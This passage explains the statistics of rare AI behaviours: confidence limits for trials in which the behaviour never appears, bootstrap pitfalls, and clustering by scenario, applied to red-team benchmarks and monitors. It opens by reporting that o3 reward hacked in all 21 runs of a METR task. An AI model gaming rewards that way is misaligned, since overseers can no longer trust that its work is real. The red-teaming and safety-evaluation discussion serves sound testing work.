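When every trial shows the behaviour, the same reasoning applies to the rate of trials without it. The exact one-sided 95% lower limit on the behaviour's rate is 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 1 − 3/n. For 20 of 20 trials, the exact limit is 86.1%. On one of METR's tasks, o3 reward hacked in all 21 runs, which supports a rate of at least 86.7% on that task if the runs were independent.

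### How many clean trials a claim needs

Before an experiment, the formula can be turned round to find how many clean trials would support a claim that the rate is below some target p₀:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀).

Rounded up, this gives 29 trials for a rate below 10%, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. Reducing the target rate tenfold takes about ten times as many trials. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) applies the calculation to a detector of AI-written text. To support the claim that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the detector would have to process 2,995 human-written documents without a false alarm.

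These are the smallest possible experiments, and a model that meets the target will often fail them. A model whose true rate is half the target has only about a 22% chance of producing no cases, and one at a tenth of the target has a 74% chance. For the 1% target, a plan that uses 473 trials and allows one case raises the chance of passing from 22% to 32% for a model with a true rate of 0.5%. The researcher has to choose the plan in advance, since one case in 299 trials does not support the claim.

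### What a clean red-team benchmark supports

Red-teaming means trying to provoke harmful behaviour, often with a fixed list of prompts. Kaur (2026) calculated what a clean result on eight such test suites would establish in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The central figure is the probability that a model with a given true rate of harmful output produces none in the test, which Kaur calls false certification.

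If the true rate is 0.1%, the probability that no trial shows the behaviour is 73.1% with the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT and 59.4% with the 520 prompts of AdvBench. It is still 12.2% with the 2,100 questions of SafetyBench, the largest of the eight suites. If the true rate is 1%, the probability is only 0.5% with AdvBench, and seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep it below 5%.

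If no AdvBench prompt produces a harmful response, the upper limit on the rate is 0.57%, or about one harmful response in 174. This is useful evidence that failures are not common, but weak evidence about a harm that would be unacceptable at one in 10,000. These calculations use only the size of each suite and assumed true rates. Not all the suites measure harmful output; SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

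Kaur also calculates how strongly a clean result should favour the lower of two candidate rates when one is half the other. If the candidates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3, because a clean result is likely under both.

Kaur concludes that for common harms, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. However, both results can favour the lower of two candidate rates. A model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure also favours 0.5% over 1%, by a factor of about 7, and a clean result favours it more strongly. When the lower candidate rate is half the higher, the two results favour different rates only if the higher rate is below about 0.27%. One reproducible failure is enough to show that the model can produce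 the harmful output at all, but no number of clean prompts can rule that out.

For rare harms, Kaur recommends using better attacks rather than more prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. In the comparison of a 0.1% harm rate with a 0.05% rate, the same increase would take about 4,400 clean prompts. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, evaluators need a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them.

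### How the prior changes a Bayesian limit

When no trial shows the behaviour, the result of a Bayesian analysis depends heavily on the prior. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates as equally plausible. After 20 trials without the behaviour, the posterior is Beta(1, 21), which puts 95% of the probability on rates below 13.3%. This is also the exact one-sided 95% upper limit for 21 trials without the behaviour, so the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra such trial.

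The Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), puts more weight near 0% and 100% than the uniform prior does. After 20 clean trials it becomes Beta(0.5, 20.5), with most of its weight near zero. The 95% point is then 9.0%, about a third lower than under the uniform prior, and the average rate is 2.4% instead of 4.5%. Many analysts regard both priors as neutral. As a confidence limit, 9.0% would be too low, because if the true rate were just above it, 20 clean trials would occur 15% of the time, more than the 5% that a 95% limit allows.

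Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that no prior is truly neutral here and that analysts should use what they already know. Both standard priors give a 50% probability to rates above 50%, which is absurd for most rare events. In their example, a new X-ray contrast agent caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, but the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients. A prior based on that figure lowers the 95% point to 0.11%.

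Most of that improvement comes from the prior. The chosen prior, Beta(0.042, 27.96), has a plausible-looking mean of 0.15%, but it puts about two thirds of its probability on rates below one in a million before any patient receives the new agent. A developer who built a similar prior from an earlier model's record would be assuming much of what the safety test is supposed to measure. Readers can judge such an analysis more easily if it also gives the result under a uniform prior.

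Winkler and colleagues have a stronger objection to using the upper limit as a cautious estimate in further calculations. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.023% for the false-positive rate. If the disorder affects one baby in 250,000, that limit implies that her chance of having it was about 2%. Their best estimate of the false-positive rate, 1 in 14,000, implies a chance of about 5%. Using the upper limit made the alarm look less serious than it was, and would do the same to an alarm from a monitor of AI behaviour that had never raised a false one.

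*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the limits become even more pessimistic when analysts add several together. Suppose a model has 300 clean trials for each of ten kinds of harm. Each limit is about 1%, so adding them gives a limit of about 10% for the total rate. But if the ten true rates added up to more than 1%, the chance of 3,000 clean trials would be below 5%, so the data support a limit of about 1% for the total.

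### When the limit is too low

All of these limits assume independent trials. If the 60-run example had produced no cases, the formula would give an upper limit of 4.9%. But those runs cover only ten scenarios. If each scenario either always or never provokes the behaviour, the researcher in effect has ten trials, and the upper limit for new scenarios is 25.9%. Red-teaming by hand can reduce the number of independent trials even further. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each one to the previous answer, has run one trial of a campaign.

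Repeated samples of one prompt may be independent, but there are often very few of them. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model produced no failures in three samples, while several prompts failed all three times. If a prompt produces no failures in three independent samples, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 63%.

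The number of trials must also not depend on the results. Suppose a team restarts its count whenever the behaviour appears and stops after 299 clean trials in a row. If the true rate is 1%, the team will reach its goal within 1,000 trials about 37% of the time, although a single planned batch of 299 would be clean only 5% of the time. Chang recommends confidence sequences for experiments without a fixed end. These intervals are wide enough to remain valid however often the researcher looks at the data.

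A limit applies only to the conditions of the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This difference is expected, because the benchmarks imitate attacks and most users are not attackers, but it matters for any claim about ordinary use. If the test leaves out a kind of request that makes up 5% of real use, and the model fails on all such requests, its failure rate in use is at least 5%, even if the test gives an upper limit of 0.57%.

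Missed cases also raise the upper limit. If the scorer detects only half of the cases where the behaviour occurs, the limit for 0 of 20 doubles to 27.8%. A later section covers scoring errors in detail.

### Searching for outputs that sampling misses

When no trial produces a harmful answer, the confidence interval for the rate always has a lower limit of zero, so the sample can't distinguish a model that never produces a harmful answer from one that does so once in a million attempts. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) replaces the zero with a positive lower bound by searching for harmful answers directly.

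The possible answers to a prompt form a tree that branches at each token (a word or part of a word), and the probability of reaching any point in it is the product of the token probabilities along the way. When the search reaches a partial answer that already counts as harmful, it adds the probability of reaching it to a running total and leaves the branch. The method assumes that a harmful beginning makes the whole answer harmful. Under this assumption, the total is a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful answer, however little of the tree the search has covered, and unlike a confidence limit it can't be wrong by chance.

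The tree is far too large to search completely, so Nazeri and colleagues use the model's internal activations to decide where to look. They average the activations separately for 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers and take the difference as a "harmful" direction. The search then favours branches that are probable and whose activations point in this direction. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful answers and the bound is lower but still valid.

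In one test, Microsoft's Phi-4 was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave a two-sided upper limit of 26.4%, which corresponds to only 12 complete answers. A search for harmful answers gave a lower bound of about 2 in 100 trillion at a temperature of 1. For a similar prompt and the smaller model Llama 3.2 3B, sampling gave an upper limit of 5.2% and the search gave a lower bound of about one in 2.4 million. A rate of one in 2.4 million could matter for a widely used model, but the Phi-4 bound shows little of practical use except that the probability is not zero.

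Each experiment, including runs at several settings, took about an hour on one Nvidia H100 GPU. The method also requires access to the model's activations and token probabilities, which outside testers often lack. Each bound applies to a single prompt. Most of the experiments used a list of forbidden words as the scorer, so an answer that declined to give a recipe but named an ingredient counted as harmful.

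The search is useful mainly when sampling finds nothing. In one experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, 8.6% of the sampled answers to a question about robbing a bank were harmful. Sampling gave a lower limit of 2.4% on the rate of harmful answers, while the search gave a lower limit of only about 4 in a billion.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the rate itself instead of a lower bound. They sample from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. This needs fewer samples than waiting for the original model to fail, but Nazeri and colleagues object that such estimates come with no guarantee of accuracy. Their own method guarantees only a lower bound. An evaluator needs an upper bound to claim that harmful answers are rare,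 and in Nazeri and colleagues' experiments that bound still came from ordinary sampling.

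## When does the bootstrap help with few trials, and when does it mislead?

The formulas in the last two sections apply to a single proportion from independent trials. Researchers also publish figures with no such formula, such as a ratio of two rates or the median score over a set of tasks. The bootstrap works for many of these. It treats the observed data as the population, draws many new samples from it, and measures how much the result varies between samples. Efron (1979) introduced it in *Bootstrap Methods*, with examples that included the median, ratios and regression. Many people now also use it for single rates, where it is about as unreliable as the Wald interval when there are few trials.

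### The percentile bootstrap step by step

The simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, turns n observed outcomes into a 95% interval in four steps:

1. Draw n outcomes at random from the n observed ones, putting each back before the next draw. In this new sample, or resample, some trials appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the figure of interest, such as the proportion of 1s, from the resample.
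3. Repeat the first two steps many times, for example 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 results. The 250th and the 9,750th are the limits of the interval.

The bootstrap standard error is the standard deviation of the 10,000 results. In the 20-run example, the observed outcomes are three 1s and seventeen 0s. One resample may contain five 1s and another none. The middle 95% of the resampled proportions runs from 0% to 30%.

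*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains the method as an extension of computing a standard error, where we substitute an estimate for the unknown variance. With the bootstrap, we substitute an estimate for the whole unknown distribution. Bootstrap results centre on the observed 15% rather than the true rate, so the method can estimate how uncertain the 15% is but can't make it more accurate.

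### Why the bootstrap adds nothing for a single rate

Suppose k of the n outcomes are 1s. A random draw from them is a 1 with probability k/n, which is the observed proportion p̂. Because each outcome goes back before the next draw, the draws are independent. The number of 1s in a resample, K*, therefore follows a binomial distribution:

P(K* = j) = C(n, j) × p̂^j × (1 − p̂)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j draws out of n. The variance of a binomial proportion then gives the bootstrap standard error directly:

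√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The bootstrap standard error is the same as the standard error in the Wald interval. The bootstrap distribution depends only on the number of successes k and the number of trials n, so resampling adds no information beyond these two numbers.

It also means that the bootstrap interval can be read from a binomial table, without simulation. For 20 trials and a probability of 15%, a count of 0 has a probability of 3.9%, so the 2.5% point is 0. Counts up to 5 have a total probability of 93.3% and counts up to 6 have 97.8%, so the 97.5% point is 6, or 30%. Simulation only adds noise. With 1,000 resamples, the upper limit comes out as 35% instead of 30% in about a fifth of analyses, and with 10,000 resamples in about 2%.

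The bootstrap interval of 0% to 30% contains no negative rates, unlike the Wald interval of −0.6% to 30.6%. But it still includes 0%, and a true rate of 0% is impossible because three trials showed the behaviour. Its upper limit is also too low, as in the Wald interval, because three or fewer cases would still occur in 10.7% of experiments if the true rate were 30%.

### Intervals with no width

If all 20 trials in an experiment have the same outcome, every bootstrap resample is identical to the data and the interval is a single point at 0% or 100%. At a true rate of 5%, this happens in 35.8% of such experiments, so coverage can't exceed 64.2% however many resamples the analyst draws.

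A bootstrap interval can collapse in much larger data sets too. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) had AI models solve each mathematics problem 64 times and had another model judge the reasoning. For each solver, they calculated the share of problems for which it found correct answers but the judge approved none of the reasoning behind them. For Qwen3.5-9B-Base, this happened on none of 122 problems, so the bootstrap with 10,000 resamples gave an interval from 0 to 0. Taşaltı and colleagues warn that this is a structural limit of resampling and does not mean the value is certain.

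The quantity here is a plain proportion, so the exact formula for zero cases works even though the bootstrap fails. For 0 of 122, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 2.4%. However, 90 of the 122 problems are really 30 problems, each in three languages. Counting only the 62 distinct problems gives a more cautious limit of 4.7%.

### Coarse steps

With 20 trials, resampled proportions are always multiples of 5%, so the limits of the interval are too. If the count rises from 3 to 4, the interval jumps from 0–30% to 5–40%.

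Coverage can also jump with a small change in the true rate. For a count of 1, the percentile interval runs from 0% to 15%. If the true rate is exactly 15%, this interval just includes it, and coverage is 95.5%. If the true rate is 15.1%, the interval misses it, and coverage falls to 82.1%. A simulation that tests only round-number rates could therefore make the method look better than it is.

Finer-grained outcomes reduce this problem. If all 20 outcomes are different numbers, such as scores with several decimals, there are about 69 billion distinct resamples, compared with only 21 possible counts of 1s when every outcome is 0 or 1.

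### Too little spread with few units

The bootstrap also underestimates variation when there are few units to resample. For 0/1 data, we can calculate the size of the error. The average value of p̂² over repeated experiments is p² + p(1 − p)/n, and so

E[p̂(1 − p̂)] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/n = p(1 − p) × (n − 1)/n.

The bootstrap's estimate of a rate's variance is too small on average by a factor of (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of units. The same factor applies to the mean of any kind of score, because the bootstrap divides the sum of squared deviations by n instead of the usual n − 1. The standard error is too small by the square root of this factor, which is about 2.5% with 20 units and hardly matters, but 18% with three.

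When each seed is a separate training run, experiments often have only three units. Suppose a researcher trains three models with the same recipe, tests each one many times, and measures rates of 10%, 15% and 35%. The probability that a bootstrap resample contains only the 10% model is 1/27, or 3.7%. This is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the lower limit is 10%, and by the same reasoning the upper limit is 35%. With three different values, the "95%" interval always runs from the lowest to the highest.

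If the rates of all the models the recipe could produce are spread symmetrically around their average, all three models' rates fall on the same side of that average a quarter of the time, so coverage is 75%. A conventional t interval allows for the small sample by multiplying the usual standard error by 4.30 instead of 1.96, which gives −13% to 53%. A rate can't be negative, but the width of this interval better reflects how little we can learn from three models.

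The bootstrap can underestimate the standard error even in a large sample if the data are divided into small groups. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* describes a British government survey of welfare cheating that sampled two people from each of many groups. Resampling within the groups gives a standard error that is √(1/2) times the correct size, or about 29% too small, however many groups there are.

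Using more resamples solves none of these problems, because it only brings the simulation closer to the exact bootstrap answer, which is itself wrong. The guide recommends 1,000 resamples for rough work and at least 10,000 when accuracy matters, but only to reduce simulation noise.

### Four adjusted versions

The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, keeps the resamples but replaces the 2.5% and 97.5% points with others. The new points are

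The 95% bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap interval takes its limits from the quantiles of the bootstrap distribution at Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z))), with z = −1.96 for the lower limit and z = 1.96 for the upper limit.

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The bias term z₀ is the value of x at which Φ(x) equals the share of resampled results below the observed one. The acceleration a measures skewness, and software estimates it by leaving out one observation at a time. If z₀ and a are both zero, the formula gives 2.5% and 97.5% again.

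For a proportion, this small correction can depend on an arbitrary choice about how the software counts resamples that tie with the observed result. In the 20-run example, 24% of resamples have exactly three 1s, like the data. If the software does not count these ties as below the observed result, BCa gives 0% to 30%, the same as the percentile method. If it counts half of them, BCa gives 5% to 35%.

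The studentised bootstrap corrects for the fact that the standard error is also an estimate. For each resample, it computes

t* = (p̂* − p̂)/SE*,

where p̂* is the resampled proportion and SE* its own estimated standard error. The limits are p̂ minus the 97.5% point of t* times the original standard error, and p̂ minus the 2.5% point times the same standard error. This works well for many kinds of continuous data, but a resample without any 1s has a standard error of zero. In the 20-run example, such resamples make up 3.9% of the total. Dividing by zero makes t* minus infinity for all of them, which is more than enough to make the upper limit infinite. If the software drops these resamples, the interval is 3.3% to 31.4%, still with a low upper limit.

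The smooth bootstrap adds a little random noise to every value it draws. If s is the sample standard deviation, noise with a standard deviation of s/√n adds s²/n to the variance. The unadjusted bootstrap has a variance of s²(n − 1)/n, so the total is s², which removes the shortfall. But the method assumes that the underlying quantity is continuous, which a 0/1 outcome is not. When all outcomes are the same, s is zero, so the method adds no noise.

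Anglin's remedy for proportions is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before resampling. In the 20-run example, the data become 4 cases in 22 trials, and each resample has 22 draws. The percentile interval is then 4.5% to 36.4%, close to the Wilson interval of 5.2% to 36.0%. With 20 trials, the adjusted bootstrap interval has exact coverage of 99.7% at a true rate of 5% and 93.9% at 15%. Adding two of each pulls the interval too far towards 50%, which lowers coverage at extreme rates in small samples.

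The imaginary case also gives the interval some width when no trial shows the behaviour. For 0 of 20 trials, the interval is 0% to 13.6%, but its upper limit is still below the exact two-sided limit of 16.8%.

### Coverage in simulations

In Anglin's simulations with a true proportion of 95%, the percentile bootstrap interval covered the true value 66% of the time with 20 trials, the same as the Wald interval. With 10 trials, coverage was 38.1%. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap did better, but its coverage was still too low with fewer than 75 trials. The bootstrap version with one added success and one added failure had acceptable coverage at every sample size and proportion tested.

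Arawjo tested more versions at the same twelve true rates as in his comparison of formulas. The table shows average coverage for 0/1 outcomes.

| Method | 15 trials | 30 trials | 50 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% |
| BCa | 67.8% | 79.2% | 87.9% | 92.9% |
| Studentised bootstrap | 59.8% | 74.0% | 77.2% | 87.5% |
| Smooth bootstrap | 72.2% | 83.6% | 89.8% | 94.2% |
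| Wald | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% |

The percentile and Wald rows never differ by more than 0.6 points, as expected from the binomial argument. The studentised version, which corrects the most in theory, does worst. All four bootstrap versions have the same lowest coverage as the Wald interval, 16.6%, probably because they all have zero width when every trial has the same outcome. With ten trials and a true rate of 2%, that happens 82% of the time.

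Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. For a single rate, this advice is easy to follow because the Wilson interval is available. As a general limit, 100 is less clear-cut, because in his samples from real benchmark results, the percentile bootstrap reached 93.6% coverage with 50 items and 94.9% with 80. For ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, it had 92.1% coverage with only 15 items.

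For very rare behaviours, 100 trials are too few. At a true rate of 2%, an experiment with 100 trials has a 13% chance of showing no cases, so the percentile bootstrap's coverage can't be above 87%.

### Figures without a convenient formula

The strongest reason to use the bootstrap is the lack of an alternative. Suppose a monitor flags 12 of 100 transcripts, 8 of them correctly, and misses 2 bad ones. Its precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are bad, is 8/12. Its recall, the share of bad transcripts that it flags, is 8/10. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

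F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) = 16/22 = 0.73,

where TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The correct flags appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so the score is not a binomial proportion and the Wilson formula does not apply. The bootstrap simply resamples the 100 transcripts and recomputes the score each time.

The bootstrap still needs enough data, including enough positive cases. Anglin simulated F1 scores for text collections in which 10% of the texts were positive. With 30 to 100 texts, the percentile bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage, partly because 30 texts contain only three positive cases on average. When one imaginary text was added to each of the four groups (correct flags, false alarms, misses and correct passes), coverage was almost always at least 95%. However, these additions also shift the results towards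 the middle of the scale. In the monitor example, they lower the F1 score at the centre of the resampling from 0.73 to 0.69.

Ratios and fitted curves raise similar difficulties. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* describes a Google team that measured the effect of advertisements with two linked regression models. A formula for the standard error was possible in theory but hard to derive, and every change to the models would have required a new one, so the team used the bootstrap. Nested data, such as several trials in each scenario, require a version of the bootstrap that resamples whole scenarios. The next section covers that version.

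Engineers at the job site Indeed argue for using the bootstrap even where formulas exist, because one procedure can cover every metric. In their simulation of a model with 70% accuracy, 200 inputs and five runs per input, the bootstrap had 95.2% coverage and a normal approximation had 94.7%, with almost identical widths. BCa made no measurable difference. Miller, whose paper on error bars recommends the normal approximation, considers bootstrapping unnecessary in such simple cases, and the engineers partly agree. Their results support using the bootstrap for moderate rates and hundreds of inputs. They tested no sample below 100 inputs, so the results are little evidence that it works with 20 trials.

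Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the bootstrap for much smaller experiments. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, researchers often train only 3 to 10 times per task because each run takes a lot of computation. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time. Their method resamples the runs separately within each task, then recomputes a summary over all tasks. Each task has few runs, but the summary draws on many in total.

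To check the method, they trained one algorithm 200 times on each of 26 games, treated the result from all 200 runs as the truth, and repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs. The percentile interval had good coverage from about 10 runs per game but was too narrow with three. The factor of √(2/3) helps explain this, because it applies within each game and averaging over 26 games doesn't remove it. For an average over many games, this kind of shrinkage would reduce the coverage of an otherwise perfect 95% interval to about 89% with three runs per game and 94% with ten.

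This recommendation for working with few runs has a limited scope, because the scores were continuous and the target quantity was performance on these 26 games, not on new ones. Agarwal and colleagues say the bootstrap is less useful for a single task with few runs, which is the situation in many safety experiments.

The bootstrap fails for some statistics, even when it is the only general method available. One example is a maximum, such as the largest number of attack steps that any run completed. No resample can contain a value above the observed maximum, so the bootstrap can't show how much further another run might get. With 20 runs and a single best one, 64% of resamples reproduce the observed maximum exactly.

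### Choosing between a formula and the bootstrap

For one rate from independent trials, the Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval is a better choice than the bootstrap at every sample size. For an average score between 0 and 1, a formula is also better in small samples. Arawjo recommends a t interval computed on the log-odds scale, which had 95.4% coverage with 15 items in his simulations, compared with 86.2% for the percentile bootstrap.

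The bootstrap is a good choice when the figure has no convenient formula and the data contain enough independent units. Arawjo's own software uses it to compare performance and cost together. A hundred units is a reasonable minimum for the plain percentile version, provided the rarest outcome that affects the figure also occurs a fair number of times. With 30 to 100 units, Anglin's added successes and failures are worthwhile for any figure calculated from 0/1 outcomes. With only a handful of units, such as three trained models, it is better to publish every value and, if an interval is necessary, to use a t interval.

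## Should runs, seeds or scenarios be treated as the independent unit?

The independent unit is whatever the researchers sampled separately from the population their claim is about. This is the scenario for a claim about new scenarios and the trained model for a claim about a training recipe, even if each model answered thousands of questions. Treating every run as independent can make the standard error several times too small.

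### The variance of a mean over scenarios

Suppose a researcher draws M scenarios at random and runs the model N times in each. Scenario i has a true rate p_i. Over all possible scenarios, these rates have mean p and variance B, the between-scenario variance. A single run in scenario i has Bernoulli variance p_i(1 − p_i), and W is the average of this variance over all possible scenarios.

The observed proportion in one scenario differs from p for two reasons. The scenario's true rate differs from p, which contributes a variance of B, and N runs only estimate that rate, which contributes W/N on average. These two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Averaging over M independent scenarios then divides the sum by M:

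Var(observed proportion) = (B + W/N)/M.

Extra runs per scenario reduce only the W part of the variance. Even with unlimited runs, B/M remains, because the researcher still has only M scenarios.

With one run per scenario, the formula reduces to the plain Bernoulli variance. The average of p_i² is p² + B, so

W = p − (p² + B) = p(1 − p) − B, and therefore B + W = p(1 − p).

Setting N = 1 gives p(1 − p)/M. The 20-run example therefore needs no correction, however much its scenarios differ from one another.

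When each scenario is run more than once, the plain formula gives a variance of p(1 − p)/(MN), which equals (B + W)/(MN). This is too small for a claim about new scenarios, because it divides B by the number of runs although the researcher drew only M scenarios. It is too large for a claim about only the tested scenarios, where the variance is W/(MN), with W averaged over those scenarios.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives the same variance and illustrates it with simulated data. The simulation had 20 tasks, with true success rates drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and 20 runs of each task. The average success rate was 48%. Its standard error was 7.3 percentage points for new tasks, 2.5 points with all 400 runs treated as independent, and 2.0 points from run-to-run variation alone. As more runs were added on the same 20 tasks,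 the standard error calculated as if all runs were independent kept shrinking, while the standard error for new tasks levelled off.

### Three standard errors for the 60-run example

In the 60-run example, the model showed the behaviour in 5 of 6 runs in one scenario, 4 of 6 in another, and none in the other eight. The choice of target quantity changes the standard error but not the observed proportion, which is 15%.

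| Calculation | Formula | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| For these ten scenarios only | √(W/(MN)) | 2.5 points |
| All 60 runs treated as independent | √(p̂(1 − p̂)/60) | 4.6 points |
| For new scenarios of the same kind | √(s²/M) | 10.1 points |

To find the standard error for these ten scenarios alone, we estimate each p_i(1 − p_i) from the observed proportions. This gives 5/6 × 1/6 = 0.139 for one scenario, 4/6 × 2/6 = 0.222 for another, and zero for the other eight. The average is 0.036, so the standard error is √(0.036/60) = 0.025.

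For new scenarios, the sample variance of the ten observed proportions, s², estimates B + W/N directly, because the proportions reflect both sources of variation. Here s² is 0.1015, so the standard error is √(0.1015/10) = 0.101. Estimated separately, B is about 0.094 and W/N about 0.007, so differences between scenarios account for 93% of the variance.

The 2.5 points is probably too low. Dividing by N − 1 instead of N within each scenario, as is usual for a sample variance, raises it to 2.7 points. That correction makes the estimated variance right on average over many experiments, but a scenario with 0 of 6 still contributes no estimated variance. If the true rate in each of those eight scenarios were 2%, there would be a 38% chance that all 48 of their runs were clean. Including the variance implied by that 2% rate would raise the original 2.5 points to 2.9.

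### The design effect and an adjusted Wilson interval

The design effect is the true variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if all runs were independent. For claims about new scenarios, the estimated design effect in the 60-run example is 0.01015/0.002125, or about 4.78. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, 60/4.78 ≈ 12.6, so the 60 runs give about as much information as 13 runs in 13 different scenarios.

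For equal numbers of runs per scenario, a standard formula gives the design effect as

1 + ρ(N − 1), where ρ = B/(B + W).

The quantity ρ, called the intraclass correlation, is 0 if all scenarios have the same true rate and 1 if each scenario either always or never provokes the behaviour, so the design effect ranges from 1 to N. With the values of B and W above, ρ is 0.69 and the design effect is 4.4. The two estimates differ because B + W, when estimated from its parts, is 0.138, slightly more than p̂(1 − p̂) = 0.1275.

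Anglin multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)² before using it in the Wilson formula, where t is the 97.5% point of Student's t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. This further reduction is needed because a few scenarios give only a rough estimate of the variance between them. For ten scenarios, t is 2.26, so the effective sample size falls from 12.6 to 9.4. The Wilson interval for a proportion of 15% is then 3.4% to 46.9%.

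If we treated all 60 runs as independent, the Wilson interval would be 8.1% to 26.1%, less than half as wide as the correct one. The 20-run example has a third as many runs, but its interval of 5.2% to 36.0% is still narrower than the correct one here because each of its runs uses a new scenario.

The adjustment is uncertain because the design effect here depends mostly on two scenarios. If ten scenarios happen to give similar proportions, the estimated design effect can fall below 1, and it is then safer to use 1. If no run shows the behaviour, both variances are zero and the design effect is undefined. Treating each scenario as one trial still works and gives the one-sided upper limit of 25.9% from the section on clean results.

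Anglin tested the adjustment on simulated texts by 2,000 people, with a classifier whose accuracy varied between people (mean 90%, standard deviation 10 points). Here people correspond to scenarios and texts to runs. With about 30 texts from each of 5 to 50 people, an Agresti-Coull interval that ignored the grouping covered the true accuracy only about 65% of the time. The design effect formula predicts this. With ρ near 0.1 and 30 texts per person, the design effect is about 4, so the interval is half as long as it should be and has roughly the coverage of an interval of plus or minus one standard error.

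With 20 people, the effective sample size raised the Agresti-Coull interval's coverage to 93.0%, and the reduction for few clusters raised it to 94.7%. The reduction made more difference to the Wilson interval when there were few people.

The correction depends on how the researcher drew the sample. When Anglin drew 1,200 texts at random from the whole collection, instead of choosing people first, the unadjusted intervals had about 95% coverage even though some texts shared an author.

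### Clustered standard errors and two kinds of bootstrap

The clustered standard error generalises the calculation to scenarios with unequal numbers of runs. In each scenario, we subtract the overall proportion from every outcome and add up the differences. We then square these totals, add them together, take the square root and divide by the total number of runs:

SE = (1/n) × √(Σ (total difference in each scenario)²).

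In the 60-run example, each scenario would have an expected 6 × 0.15 = 0.9 cases if every scenario had the same rate. The observed counts differ from 0.9 by 4.1 in one scenario, 3.1 in another and −0.9 in each of the other eight. The squares of these ten differences sum to 32.9, so the standard error is √32.9/60 = 0.096. This is slightly below 0.101 because the formula divides by M, whereas a sample variance divides by M − 1. Multiplying by √(10/9) removes the difference.

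Miller applied clustered standard errors to Anthropic models' results on three tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Knowing that questions are grouped is therefore not enough to predict how large the correction will be.

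The cluster bootstrap applies the same idea to figures that have no convenient formula. It draws M scenarios with replacement, keeps all the runs from each, and recomputes the figure. The hierarchical bootstrap also draws N runs with replacement within each chosen scenario.

For the 60-run example, resampling individual runs gives a percentile interval of 6.7% to 25%. The cluster and hierarchical bootstraps both give 0% to 36.7%. Their lower limit is zero because 10.7% of resamples contain neither of the two scenarios that provoked the behaviour. As in the section on the bootstrap, the true rate cannot be 0%, since the behaviour occurred, and the upper limit is well below the adjusted Wilson limit of 46.9%.

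The hierarchical bootstrap counts chance variation between runs twice, because the scenarios' observed proportions already include it and resampling the runs adds it again. This makes the interval too wide, but with few scenarios it also offsets the bootstrap's usual understatement of the variance, a factor of (M − 1)/M. With 20 scenarios and ρ = 0.1, the two effects together overstate the variance by about 45% with 3 runs per scenario and about 17% with 30.

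Anglin's simulations fit this pattern. With about 3 texts per person, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was close to 95% and the hierarchical bootstrap's was too high. With about 30 texts per person and 20 people, coverage was 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for the hierarchical one. For these figures, Anglin added an imaginary person with one success and one failure to each bootstrap. Without that addition, the cluster bootstrap's coverage with 30 texts per person never reached 95%, and it was below 90% with fewer than 20 people.

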